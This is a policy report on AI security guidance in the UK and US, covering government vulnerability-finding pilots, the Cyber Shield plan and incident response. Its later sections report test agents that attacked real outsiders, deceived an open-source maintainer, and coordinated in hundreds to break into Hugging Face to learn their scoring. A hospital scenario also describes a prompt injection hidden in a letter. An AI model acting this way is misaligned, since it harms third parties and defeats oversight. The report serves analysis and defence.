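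Other guidance on the same subject followed quickly. On 2 November NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI incidents that it had held in May, before most of the escapes, with more than 400 participants. The report sets out plans to update NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and to do further work on the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Ten days later the Australian Signals Directorate, the parent of Australia's cyber agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), on testing how well agents can hack. It recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and practising emergency shutdowns, and it warns testers not to rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The advice is consistent with the American text, but a laboratory that works in both countries now has two documents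 to compare.

### Does it matter who signs?

| Text | Led by | AI institute among the authors | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | NCSC and CISA | No | Companies that provide AI systems |
| British code, then EN 304 223 | Science department with the NCSC, then ETSI | None visible | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| May 2026 guidance on agents | Australia's cyber agency, with five others | No | Organisations that build or use agents |
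| October 2026 practices | CAISSI, the NSA and CISA | Yes | Laboratories that train or test very capable agents |

The agencies could write most of this guidance without the institutes, because most of the advice is about passwords, permissions, logs and suppliers. A network specialist doesn't need to know how a model works to recommend that it shouldn't have access to the payroll system. Security managers also take guidance more seriously when it has an agency's name on it, and many of them have never heard of an AI institute.

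An institute has more to add when the advice depends on how a model is likely to behave. Drafters need to know whether a clear instruction will keep an agent within bounds, how often a good test result is misleading, and whether one AI system can be trusted to watch another. CAISSI's involvement in the October text fits this pattern, since the text was meant for laboratories that test frontier models. But it is hard to tell which passages the center wrote, and the May text also covered agents' own behaviour without crediting an institute. AISI may have advised on the May text privately. If so, a published credit would have done the agencies no harm and would have shown readers that someone had tested the advice on real models.

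### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

The summer of 2026 is the best evidence that written guidance doesn't change much. Limiting access and monitoring systems had been standard advice for decades, and the NCSC and CISA had applied it to AI in 2023. Yet experts told CyberScoop that the developers' test environments lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. The developers were some of the richest technology companies in the world, with large security teams. AISI, a government body with the NCSC as a partner, also failed to follow this kind of advice. If these organisations didn't follow it, a district council probably hasn't either.

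There is little direct evidence on how widely organisations have adopted the guidance. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who advises companies on cyber incidents, said in October that not many organisations had updated their response plans for AI (Hengesbaugh, 2026, *Thought for the week*). He sees many such plans, but his remark is an impression, not a survey finding. It is also too early to judge the later texts, since the May guidance was only weeks old when the escapes began.

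Defenders of voluntary guidance can argue that it becomes harder to ignore over time. ETSI's standard requires operators to investigate outside suppliers and recommends making sure that those suppliers follow it too. One large customer can use enforceable contracts to push dozens of suppliers to comply. ETSI has also published a method for checking whether a system conforms, which buyers can ask suppliers to use. The law firm Crowell advises clients to keep records of how they reduced the risks, presumably because a judge or regulator may ask why a company ignored advice from the cyber agencies of five governments. The firm gains business when clients are worried, but its advice is sound.

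Lawmakers can also adopt an existing text much faster than they can write a new one. The current code would be an obvious text to use for Britain's planned statutory code. EN 304 223 has no such legal backing in the EU so far. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind it in its entry for the standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025).

Making everything compulsory would also have drawbacks, most clearly for incident reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Those details help others prevent the next incident, but they would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. A company that is legally required to report may do so promptly but let its lawyers remove everything useful. Rules for basic controls don't have this problem, because a regulator can check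 whether a test machine has an open internet connection without anyone having to admit a failure. After the summer, it is hard to see why such controls should remain optional for laboratories that test hacking agents.

### A hospital with an AI agent

Suppose a British hospital wants an AI agent to handle referrals. The agent would read letters from family doctors, look up each patient's record, book an appointment and write to the patient. The hospital buys the agent from a software company and asks its own security manager to check the official guidance.

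The hospital is a system operator in ETSI's terms. If it adapts the model, for example by training it further on old referral letters, it also becomes a developer and has to meet more requirements, such as documenting that data. The May guidance applies because the hospital is deploying an agent. The October practices come from American agencies and are mainly for laboratories, but the manager may use some of them.

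Under all three texts, the first step would be to limit what the agent can reach. It needs to see appointment slots, contact details and perhaps part of the medical record, but it doesn't need to change prescriptions, read staff email or browse the web. The texts also broadly agree on testing. ETSI requires the hospital to test before launch and recommends independent testers, while the American agencies recommend outside evaluators and testing the controls as well as the agent. ETSI also requires the hospital to log what the agent does, and the October text recommends practising how to switch it off.

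The texts disagree on whether the agent should have this job at all. Referral letters are full of sensitive data, so on a strict reading of the May guidance, the hospital should keep agents away from them and start with a low-risk task, such as answering questions about parking. ETSI would let the hospital go ahead once it had assessed the risks and chosen controls that it could afford and was comfortable with. The manager could satisfy both by starting with an agent that reads letters with the patient's name and diagnosis removed and only suggests a slot, which a clerk then books. The hospital could give the agent more access after some months of good results, but it would save much less of its clerks' time than it had hoped.

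Suppose someone sends the hospital a false referral letter with hidden instructions that make the agent email out a list of patients. ETSI would treat this as an attack that the system should have withstood. Under the American definition, it isn't primarily a control incident, because an outsider gave the instruction. It would be one if the agent sent the same list through its own misjudgement. The harm to patients' privacy is the same in both cases, so the hospital needs one plan that covers both and can classify the incident later.

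The guidance also conflicts on speed. The NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours. ETSI wants users to be told about model updates in advance, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The manager can install an urgent security patch to the surrounding software the same evening and hold back a new model until staff have tried it on old letters. This works only if the supplier delivers the patch and the model separately, so the hospital should agree this in the contract.

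Switching the agent off is also more complicated in the hospital than in a laboratory, where stopping a test only causes a delay. Referrals would pile up, including some for suspected cancer. Japan's AISI warns in its incident guide that organisations that can't see what their AI is doing may shut down far more than they need to. The hospital would need clerks who can still book appointments by hand, and a way to stop the agent's outgoing messages without losing the letters it hasn't read yet.

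Finally, the manager would check what the hospital owes a patient whose appointment the agent wrongly cancels. ETSI recommends supporting end-users and "affected entities" after a cyber security incident. A patient who never uses the system isn't an end-user, and the standard defines affected entities as those *not* directly affected by an AI system or its decisions. The "not" is almost certainly a drafting mistake, which ETSI copied from the British code. But read literally, the definition leaves out the patient, so the hospital would have to decide for itself who rings to apologise and finds a new date.

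## Using frontier models to defend government systems

Even a department that follows all the official guidance has years of old code with unnoticed flaws. In 2026 the British government began to look for these flaws with frontier models, the same kind that AISI tests as attackers. A first pilot spent £13,000 on model use in a month, and by October two pilots had reported 1,352 vulnerabilities. The pilots are good evidence that models can find real weaknesses cheaply, but weaker evidence that departments can check and repair them as fast as the models find them. The NCSC's much larger plan, Cyber Shield, would require departments to keep up in this way.

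### The first pilot

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and what was then the science department, ran the pilot and published the results in June 2026. The pilot was part of a January plan to improve security across the public sector. Ministers had reason to hurry. According to UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), an attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the NHS, had delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

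Once a week, teams from nine government organisations met in person to search their own code for flaws, working closely with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Each week GC3 noted what had worked, and the teams built on that.

They searched only public code. British departments publish new source code by default, which saves them from writing the same thing twice. Reviewers had checked this code before publication, so departments could send it to an AI company with little further review. But an attacker could have downloaded the same code, paid for the same models and run the same search.

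### Three ways to organise the search

One team put each repository (the store of a program's code) through six AI agents in turn, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read the previous one's work and challenged it. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after working out that a backup mechanism was in place. The agents could not escalate anything themselves. A team member checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed, and dealt with the false alarms.

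Another team began with conventional scanners, programs that look for known patterns such as a password left in the code or an outdated component. Scanners give the same answer every time but are poor at judging whether a pattern matters. The team ranked the scanners' results and gave them to a model as leads. The model read the code and compared it with standard catalogues of software weaknesses. Separate agents checked whether several findings could combine into a more serious problem, and a last stage confirmed which findings were plausible.

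A department with hundreds of services turned an audit of them into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude models, each covering one subject. The check would then be done the same way no matter who ran it or on which repository.

All three designs address the same problem, that a model simply asked to look for flaws will report too many. GC3 did not publish separate results for each team, so outsiders can't tell which design worked best. The teams also borrowed from one another as they worked, which was sensible for finding flaws but would have made any comparison unreliable.

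### What £32 buys

The teams reported 407 findings. The most serious could have let an outsider get past a login, see private data or run code on a government system. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The models' token bill works out as follows:

£13,000 / 407 findings ≈ £32 per finding

That is also about £1,400 for each organisation, which almost any department could afford. But the token bill leaves out most of the work, including the time of the teams and of the AISI and NCSC specialists, and the writing, testing and installing of repairs. If checking each finding took two hours at £50 an hour (both invented figures), the checking alone would cost about £40,700, three times as much as the tokens.

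The number of findings also needs careful interpretation. Some were not urgent because departments already knew about the weaknesses and had other protections in place. If only a quarter of the findings had been new and worth fixing, each useful one would have cost about £128 in tokens. GC3 has not said how many false alarms staff had to read and reject, a figure that would help other organisations plan their own searches.

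Press coverage dropped some of these distinctions within days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* opened by reporting that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". GC3 had reported repairs only to critical weaknesses and to high-risk ones that departments judged exploitable, and had not said how many were repaired.

### Organising, checking and repairing

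GC3's main lesson was that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used. Teams got the best results by giving a model one narrow task at a time within a fixed sequence. With the right set-up, many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code, which is consistent with AISI's research.

A model's weakness at long tasks mattered less in the pilot than in AISI's cyber ranges, where one model succeeds every time and its predecessor never does. A model in a range has to plan for hours by itself, whereas people did much of the planning in the pilot when they divided the job into steps.

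In the week that GC3 published its results, the United States barred non-American users from Anthropic's most powerful models, and Infosecurity Magazine asked what this would mean for the hackathons. The second pilot went ahead. A government that depends on foreign developers may lose access to their best models for a while, but this would harm its defences less than it first appears if slightly weaker models are nearly as good at reading code.

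Checking was the bottleneck because agents produced possible findings far faster than people could confirm them. Poorly targeted searches wasted tokens on unimportant code, and weak filtering left already stretched security teams to sort the results. GC3 recommends choosing targets carefully and discarding low-confidence findings before a person reads them. A better model could make the bottleneck worse if it finds more, unless it is also better at identifying its own false alarms.

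Confirmed flaws then went into the same queue as every other repair. GC3 thinks models show promise for fixing flaws too, but each patch a model drafts adds to the work people have to review.

Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that models were finding flaws in government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). If finding a flaw now takes a day and repairing it still takes a month, a department that scans everything will have a long list of unrepaired flaws. As long as nobody steals the list, the department is still better off than one that doesn't know about its flaws.

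### AISI searches its own cloud

AISI tried something similar on its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. For two weeks, its engineers, security staff and cyber testers used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the platform's settings. They worked on a staging copy, which held no real data, to avoid disturbing AISI's researchers. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or passwords.

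AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods:

| Method | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Reviewed the platform's source code for weaknesses | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
| Automated probing | Worked alone in the staging copy, trying to reach forbidden data | Found a serious, previously unknown mistake |
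| Working with a specialist | Proposed each action for a security researcher to approve | Found the same mistake |

Code reading took the least effort to start but the most human time overall. Some of the reported weaknesses were deliberate compromises by AISI's engineers, and others were already covered by protections elsewhere in the system. Only the engineers who knew the platform best, whose time was the most expensive, could tell these from the real problems.

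The mistake that the other two methods found would have let one researcher reach another's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 worth of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. AISI has since fixed the mistake.

AISI got more for its £150 than GC3 did for its £32, because the model had shown that the route worked by following it to the end. A finding from code reading is only a suspicion until somebody confirms it, and much of the real cost comes from confirming it. GC3's teams were all reading code, which was AISI's noisiest method. This probably explains why they put so much effort into agents that challenge one another.

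Probing a running system also tests whether its defenders would notice an attack, which reading the code cannot do. One basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the AI agent's activity, while more advanced monitoring picked up some of its more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other identities. But an agent probing a real benefits or tax system might damage it, so a department would need a faithful copy like AISI's, and departments with very old systems may not have one.

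AISI had an unusual advantage because the models, the cyber testers and the engineers who built the platform were all in one organisation. Most departments would have to bring in at least one of the three. But every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, so a department could start with whatever model it already has.

### From 407 findings to 1,352 vulnerabilities

GC3 planned a second pilot with more departments, more models, and code that the government doesn't publish. Private code has had fewer outside readers, so it may contain more undiscovered flaws, but departments have to be more careful about sending it to an AI company.

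On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the two pilots had found 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He credited the Government Cyber Unit and announced an urgent extension of the work. The culture department confirmed the findings on 1 December. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the project is called Dromos and that the extra funding is £24 million. That is about 1,800 times the first pilot's token bill, so most of it will presumably pay for people and repairs.

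If the total of 1,352 findings includes the first pilot's 407, the second pilot produced 945. Official descriptions differ, so it is difficult to know how many of the 1,352 were real flaws that departments have now removed.

| Source | Wording | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| *When AI Leaves the Lab*, June | 407 "findings" | Reports of varying seriousness, some of them already dealt with |
| Narayan, October | AI used to "find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities" | Real flaws, all dealt with in some way |
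| Cabinet Office, October, summary | "identified and addressed over 1,000 vulnerabilities" | The same |
| Cabinet Office, October, main text | Helped to "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities" | Possible flaws, all repaired |

A *potential* vulnerability may turn out to be harmless, and *identifying* one means only reporting it. *Addressing* it could mean installing a patch, adding a protection elsewhere, switching off an unused service, or deciding that the risk is small enough to accept. "Fix" is the strongest of these words, but the Cabinet Office used it for flaws described only as "potential".

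The safest reading is that AI helped departments produce 1,352 reports of possible weaknesses, and that departments dealt with these in various ways and repaired all the critical ones. This is a useful result, particularly as the government says it found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. But the figure doesn't show that attackers had 1,352 ways in. Chapman points out that the government has not broken it down by severity or department, so a thousand of the reports could be trivial.

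Narayan gave the BBC another figure in October, saying that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. If he meant the same two pilots, the other 850 or so flaws were either already known or unconfirmed.

The total also doesn't show how many flaws remain. Departments depend on much software they did not write, and searching their own repositories does little to find new flaws in it. In October, flaws known as PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline. PHP is a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use, and no department could have removed those flaws by fixing its own code.

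Figures on repairs would be more informative than a larger total. The government could publish how many reports staff confirmed, how many of the confirmed flaws departments fixed, and how long the fixes took. Departments that track the work properly will already have most of this information.

### Cyber Shield

In the pilots, people checked and fixed what the models found. The NCSC eventually wants AI agents to do much of this work across the country, under a plan called Cyber Shield. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would detect intruders, contain them and repair the damage. Ministers and officials first mentioned the idea at the NCSC's annual conference in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly, and the NCSC published its plans in early July.

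The NCSC is preparing for attacks it expects but does not often see. It said it had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks" that ran from start to finish on real systems, according to SecurityWeek. But defences on this scale take years to build. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in May that the new capability would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

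Futurescot describes six capabilities that Cyber Shield will need, some of which require further research. The pilots and the NCSC's existing services give a rough idea of how close each one is to being ready.

| Capability | Nearest thing today | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, explainable AI that owners trust to change live systems | Models that suggest findings and patches | Evidence that they can act safely without a person checking |
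| Agents that each organisation controls but that work together nationally | Little beyond research | A secure way for agents to identify and trust one another |
| Automated discovery and repair of weaknesses | Discovery, in the two pilots | Automated repair |
| Detection and response across organisations in real time | Warnings that mostly rely on people to act | Speed, and agreement on what to share |
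| National scanning of important networks and websites | The NCSC's Active Cyber Defence programme | Wider coverage |
| Automatic national measures, such as blocking malicious domains | Blocking for public bodies | Extending it to the rest of the country |

Scanning and blocking are the closest to ready, since they mostly extend what the NCSC already does. They are also easy to reverse, because an operator can unblock a website blocked by mistake. Letting an agent alter a live system is much riskier. At AISI, models reported deliberate design choices as serious flaws. A person can ignore such a report, but an agent with permission to make repairs might "fix" the design and stop a hospital's records from loading. If deployed nationally, it could make the same mistake in many hospitals at once.

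A critic quoted by SecurityBrief UK thinks the government has its priorities wrong. Nearly a third of government IT is outdated, according to the National Audit Office, and half of the vulnerable systems have no fully funded repair plan. In critical infrastructure, the equipment between office networks and industrial machinery often goes unpatched because neither team considers it their responsibility. An agent can't repair a machine that the machine's owner doesn't know about, and national scanning could find only those forgotten machines that are visible from the internet.

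The objection is strong, and GC3's experience supports it, since repair was already slower than discovery in the pilots. Still, the two kinds of work need not compete for the same people. The government can fund research on defensive agents while departments replace old computers, as long as it doesn't treat the research as a substitute for replacing them.

The critic also complained in July that Cyber Shield had no budget or timetable. The October Budget package included £60 million for it, of which £25 million is a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. Another £70 million will pay for a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan notes that the Treasury did not say when the tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight.

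Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC acknowledges "significant delivery challenges". The agency plans to start in targeted areas, with people who already defend government and infrastructure networks. It also wants the capability to be "sovereign", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. That will be difficult while the best models are American. A British company could build the agents and the system that controls them, but a foreign government could still cut off the model the agents run on, as Washington briefly showed it might.

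#### AISI's missing role

Futurescot names the NCSC and the science department as Cyber Shield's developers and doesn't mention AISI. AISI may well be helping anyway, since GC3 said that both AISI and the NCSC would continue to evaluate AI for defence. AISI received a separate £120 million in October. The NCSC has invited universities, infrastructure operators, frontier AI companies and cyber security firms to take part in Cyber Shield, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

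A formal role for AISI would make sense, because the first of the six capabilities depends largely on how models behave. Before a water company lets an agent change its network, someone has to find out how often the agent is wrong, whether it hides its mistakes, and whether an attacker can turn it against the company. AISI already studies all three questions.

### The American clearinghouse

The most similar American programme is Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which appears to be the one President Trump ordered in June. Unlike the departments in the British pilots, which searched code they were responsible for, a clearinghouse has to rely on others to fix the vulnerabilities.

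*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help would be valuable. GC3's teams struggled to sort 407 findings from nine cooperating organisations, and a national clearinghouse would have to sort findings for companies that may not answer its messages.

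## When AI agents cause incidents

In July 2026, AI agents in hacking tests at AISI and at OpenAI attacked outsiders without being told to. Only the people running such a test can switch the agents off, and the victims may not know who is running it. Britain had no plan for putting victims in touch with those people, and AISI's public account of its incident does not show what part, if any, the NCSC played in the response. The British government is now writing such a plan, and Japan's institute has a method for preparing AI systems for incidents. A British bill that touches on AI incidents had nearly completed its passage through Parliament by early December.

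### AISI's test of July 2026

While comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models never did in 44 runs. These rates are rough because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its volunteer maintainer into accepting the change.

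AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests, which helped make this possible. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the incidents, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

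On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. They also cut off AISI's own researchers from its most capable models. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Staff detected it through general network monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

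AISI has found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm, and that no technical barrier would have prevented it if people had been less alert.

It is unclear what the agents thought they were doing, though this made no difference to the developers they targeted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning that the website it was using was probably real. The agent still seems to have treated the developers it found there as characters in the exercise.

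AISI announced that staff must now justify internet access for each test, and that finer controls will limit what agents can reach online. New monitoring will track tests as they run and can block an action. AISI is also checking that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, and looking for similar behaviour in past tests. According to iTnews, it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, by the time of its technical report. One person would need about six working years to read that many messages at ten seconds each, so software has to do most of this work.

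Some commentators had wondered whether incidents of this kind were a stunt to show off the developers' new products, the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. AISI sells no models, so its experience makes that less likely. (An institute that warns about AI does benefit from public attention, but few would choose to get it this way.)

### What the NCSC did

AISI ran the response itself. It told GitHub, where the agents had been active, about the incident and worked with GitHub's staff to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had approached. It also contacted the other affected parties and continued to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI mentions the NCSC only as a source of guidance and of the free Early Warning service.

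The NCSC may have helped in private. AISI is a government body that had just declared a security incident, so someone there probably contacted the NCSC. But the incident required less help from the NCSC than most, because no victim had systems to restore, and AISI already had the evidence and people who could interpret it.

The drawback is that AISI was investigating itself. It planned an independent review by METR, but was still working out the scope when it published its account. The account was out by 5 August, when the programmer Willison (2026) linked to it.

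The NCSC's best-documented contribution was its advice on AI agents, published by 20 August, which recommends sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The technology adviser Heaton (2026) reports in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that several recent incidents prompted the advice and that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much an agent may do without a person's approval, to use stronger controls the more freedom they allow, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. In July, AISI's agents had been working alone with some of those features disabled, so safety depended almost entirely on the controls around them.

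### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the testers would score them.

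In both the AISI and OpenAI cases, the agents were trying to do well in a test, and some cooperated without being told to. But OpenAI's agents succeeded in breaking into Hugging Face, and there were hundreds of them. AISI's agents did not have to escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. A laboratory with perfect containment would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but could still have repeated AISI's mistake by allowing internet access.

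OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July, according to iTnews, four days before AISI's agents first went out of bounds. AISI kept internet access open, a risk it had accepted with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough. A government body whose job is to understand these models failed to change its settings within four days of a public warning, so a busy company seems unlikely to do better. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July.

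It is unclear which American agency, if any, led the response to the Hugging Face break-in, or what CISA and CAISI did. Neither had an obvious duty to take charge, because neither has much authority over a private company like OpenAI. Both have since helped write the October guidance that asks laboratories to notify the government.

### Why ordinary incident response fits badly

Most of what cyber security agencies have learned from decades of responding to break-ins still applies when AI agents cause incidents, but their procedures rely on assumptions that don't fit these incidents well.

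Responders normally begin by asking who is attacking and why, because the answer helps them decide where to look next. A criminal gang wants a ransom, for example, while a foreign intelligence service wants secrets. An AI agent may be trying only to get a better test score. Analysts have no earlier attacks by the agent to compare with, police can't arrest it, and governments can't impose sanctions on it. To the victim it looks like an ordinary hacker, so the victim will probably report a crime and wait for news of a suspect.

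After most break-ins, the best evidence is on the victim's computers, and the victim is usually glad to hand it over. When an AI agent causes the incident, the best evidence is the developer's or tester's transcript of nearly everything the agent did, which often includes its written reasoning. The NCSC can't demand that transcript from an American company. If the agent also used other firms' tools or data, the evidence may be split among four or five organisations, none of which has all of it.

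The Cabinet Office warned in October that a major incident involving agents could move "quicker and wider" than those governments are used to. The number of agents matters as much as their speed. Catching one human intruder usually ends the intrusion, but stopping one agent may not. A laboratory may be running hundreds of copies of the same model on the same task, and whatever led one copy to break in may lead the others to do the same.

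Incidents caused by AI agents are easier to stop than attacks by foreign hackers, because the organisation running the agents can switch them off, as AISI did in an hour. But any accounts or programs an agent has set up elsewhere may still work after it is stopped, and at AISI other agents picked up and used what an earlier one had left.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model over a weekend, and one agent gets onto the internet and into the network of a British company that manages computers for several small water suppliers. Suppose also that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament is still considering, has become law. The times below are invented.

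| Hours after the break-in | What happens | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the company's network | Nobody has noticed |
| 3 | The company's night engineer sees a strange login | The company cuts off a server and rings the NCSC |
| 4 | The NCSC looks for a known criminal group and finds no match | The NCSC warns the water suppliers; each supplier decides whether to disconnect |
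| 7 | The developer's monitoring flags the run | The developer decides whether to stop one agent or the whole test, and whom to tell |
| 9 | The developer rings AISI, the British body it knows best | AISI passes the news to the NCSC, which connects it with the company's call |
| 12 | AISI's staff go through the transcript | The developer decides how much of it to share; AISI judges whether other copies of the model might do the same |
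| 27 | The company owes its regulator a first report, 24 hours after noticing the login | The company decides what it knows well enough to include |
| 75 | The company owes a fuller report, 72 hours after noticing the login | The NCSC advises on repairs; the company decides when to reconnect |
| 168 | The developer wants to resume testing | The developer decides; AISI can only advise |

The NCSC spends five hours looking for a criminal who doesn't exist, and for the last two of them the developer has a record that would explain the incident. So the call at hour 9 probably matters more than any technical skill. In this example, it depends on the developer's goodwill and on somebody at AISI answering the phone on a Saturday night. If the developer had told only the White House, the news might have taken days to reach London.

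AISI and the NCSC also need each other in the twelfth hour. AISI's staff can see from the transcript that the agent was trying to get a file to help with its test, not to tamper with pumps or chlorine. The NCSC still has to check the suppliers' control systems, because the agent could have damaged the water supply by accident on its way to the file, and a criminal could have used the same route later. It can use the transcript to decide which systems to check first.

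The last decision is the most one-sided because the developer alone judges whether its new safeguards are good enough to start again, even though the company and its customers bore the risk and the NCSC did much of the work. AISI could ask the developer to let it test the safeguards but cannot require it to agree.

### Britain's October package

On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. AISI, the NCSC and the culture department are doing this together. He began his statement by promising to "establish a specialist capability" for major incidents, but later described the work as "developing our plans", with more to follow in the coming weeks and months. The second description is probably more accurate. The government has not said which of the three bodies would lead.

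Ministers also want a way to identify and report near-misses, so that organisations can learn from each other's. AISI's four days in July are a good argument for this. They also suggest that a report isn't enough, and that someone has to turn it into a short instruction, such as "close your internet access until you have checked these settings", and send it to everyone running similar tests.

Dan Jarvis, the security minister, is to lead a wider programme against cyber attacks, and a National Cyber Action Plan is due "soon", according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

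### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill would extend Britain's cyber security rules for essential services to more companies, including those that manage other organisations' computers. A regulated organisation would have to send a first report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, and a fuller one within 72 hours. Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive the reports, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The rules would also cover serious incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately interrupting the service, which an agent that quietly copies files might well do. Data centres and other technology providers would then have to tell the customers the incident had probably harmed.

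In February an MP, Iqbal Mohamed, proposed adding AI to these reports. Organisations would have had to state whether an incident involved a machine-learning system failing in a way new to their sector. The national incident response team would have had 72 hours to pass the technical details of AI-related incidents to AISI. Written evidence published by UK Parliament supports this, arguing that the Bill measures incidents by quantities such as the number of users affected, even though unpredictability is itself a warning sign with AI. It also argues that AISI can't learn to recognise patterns without a steady supply of incident data.

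Narayan opposed the amendments at the committee stage, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The Bill didn't single out any other source of risk for reporting, and he thought that including AI would give it "undue priority". The committee dropped the proposal. His argument was reasonable at the time, since a water supplier has to recover its systems whatever broke them. A company that has lost a server doesn't need to know whether an AI agent was responsible. But the invented incident shows that AISI does, because other copies of the agent may still be running.

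Eight months later, after several real incidents, the same minister was looking for ways to include AI in the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI incidents happen and prevent similar ones. Most of the detail would come later, in secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

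Smith (2026) argues in an UnHerd opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the new clause goes much further. She writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and punish those that refused. The law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had perhaps a day to examine it.

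She also worries that companies will delay releasing their models in Britain. In research she cites from the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The figures predate the clause, so they can't show its effect. The higher EU figure fits her view that stricter rules delay releases, though Britain and the EU differ in many other ways. Her complaint about scrutiny is harder to answer, because if Parliament settles the powers now and ministers write the details afterwards, nobody voting on the clause can know which incidents a company will have to report.

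Computer Weekly describes a further-reaching proposal by another MP, Alex Sobel, with the support of 11 MPs, for emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. The government has not endorsed it. These powers would not have helped in the invented incident, because the agent was running in America. They would be more useful against an agent on British computers whose owner could not be reached or refused to act.

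The Bill has moved faster than some people feared. When the prime minister split AI and cyber security between departments in the summer, James Morris, head of the think tank CSBR, warned that the change could stall it, according to Pinsent Masons. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. As of 5 December, the Bill is not law and its text could still change, because the Lords are due to examine the Commons' own changes on 7 December.

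### Japan's AI Incident Response System

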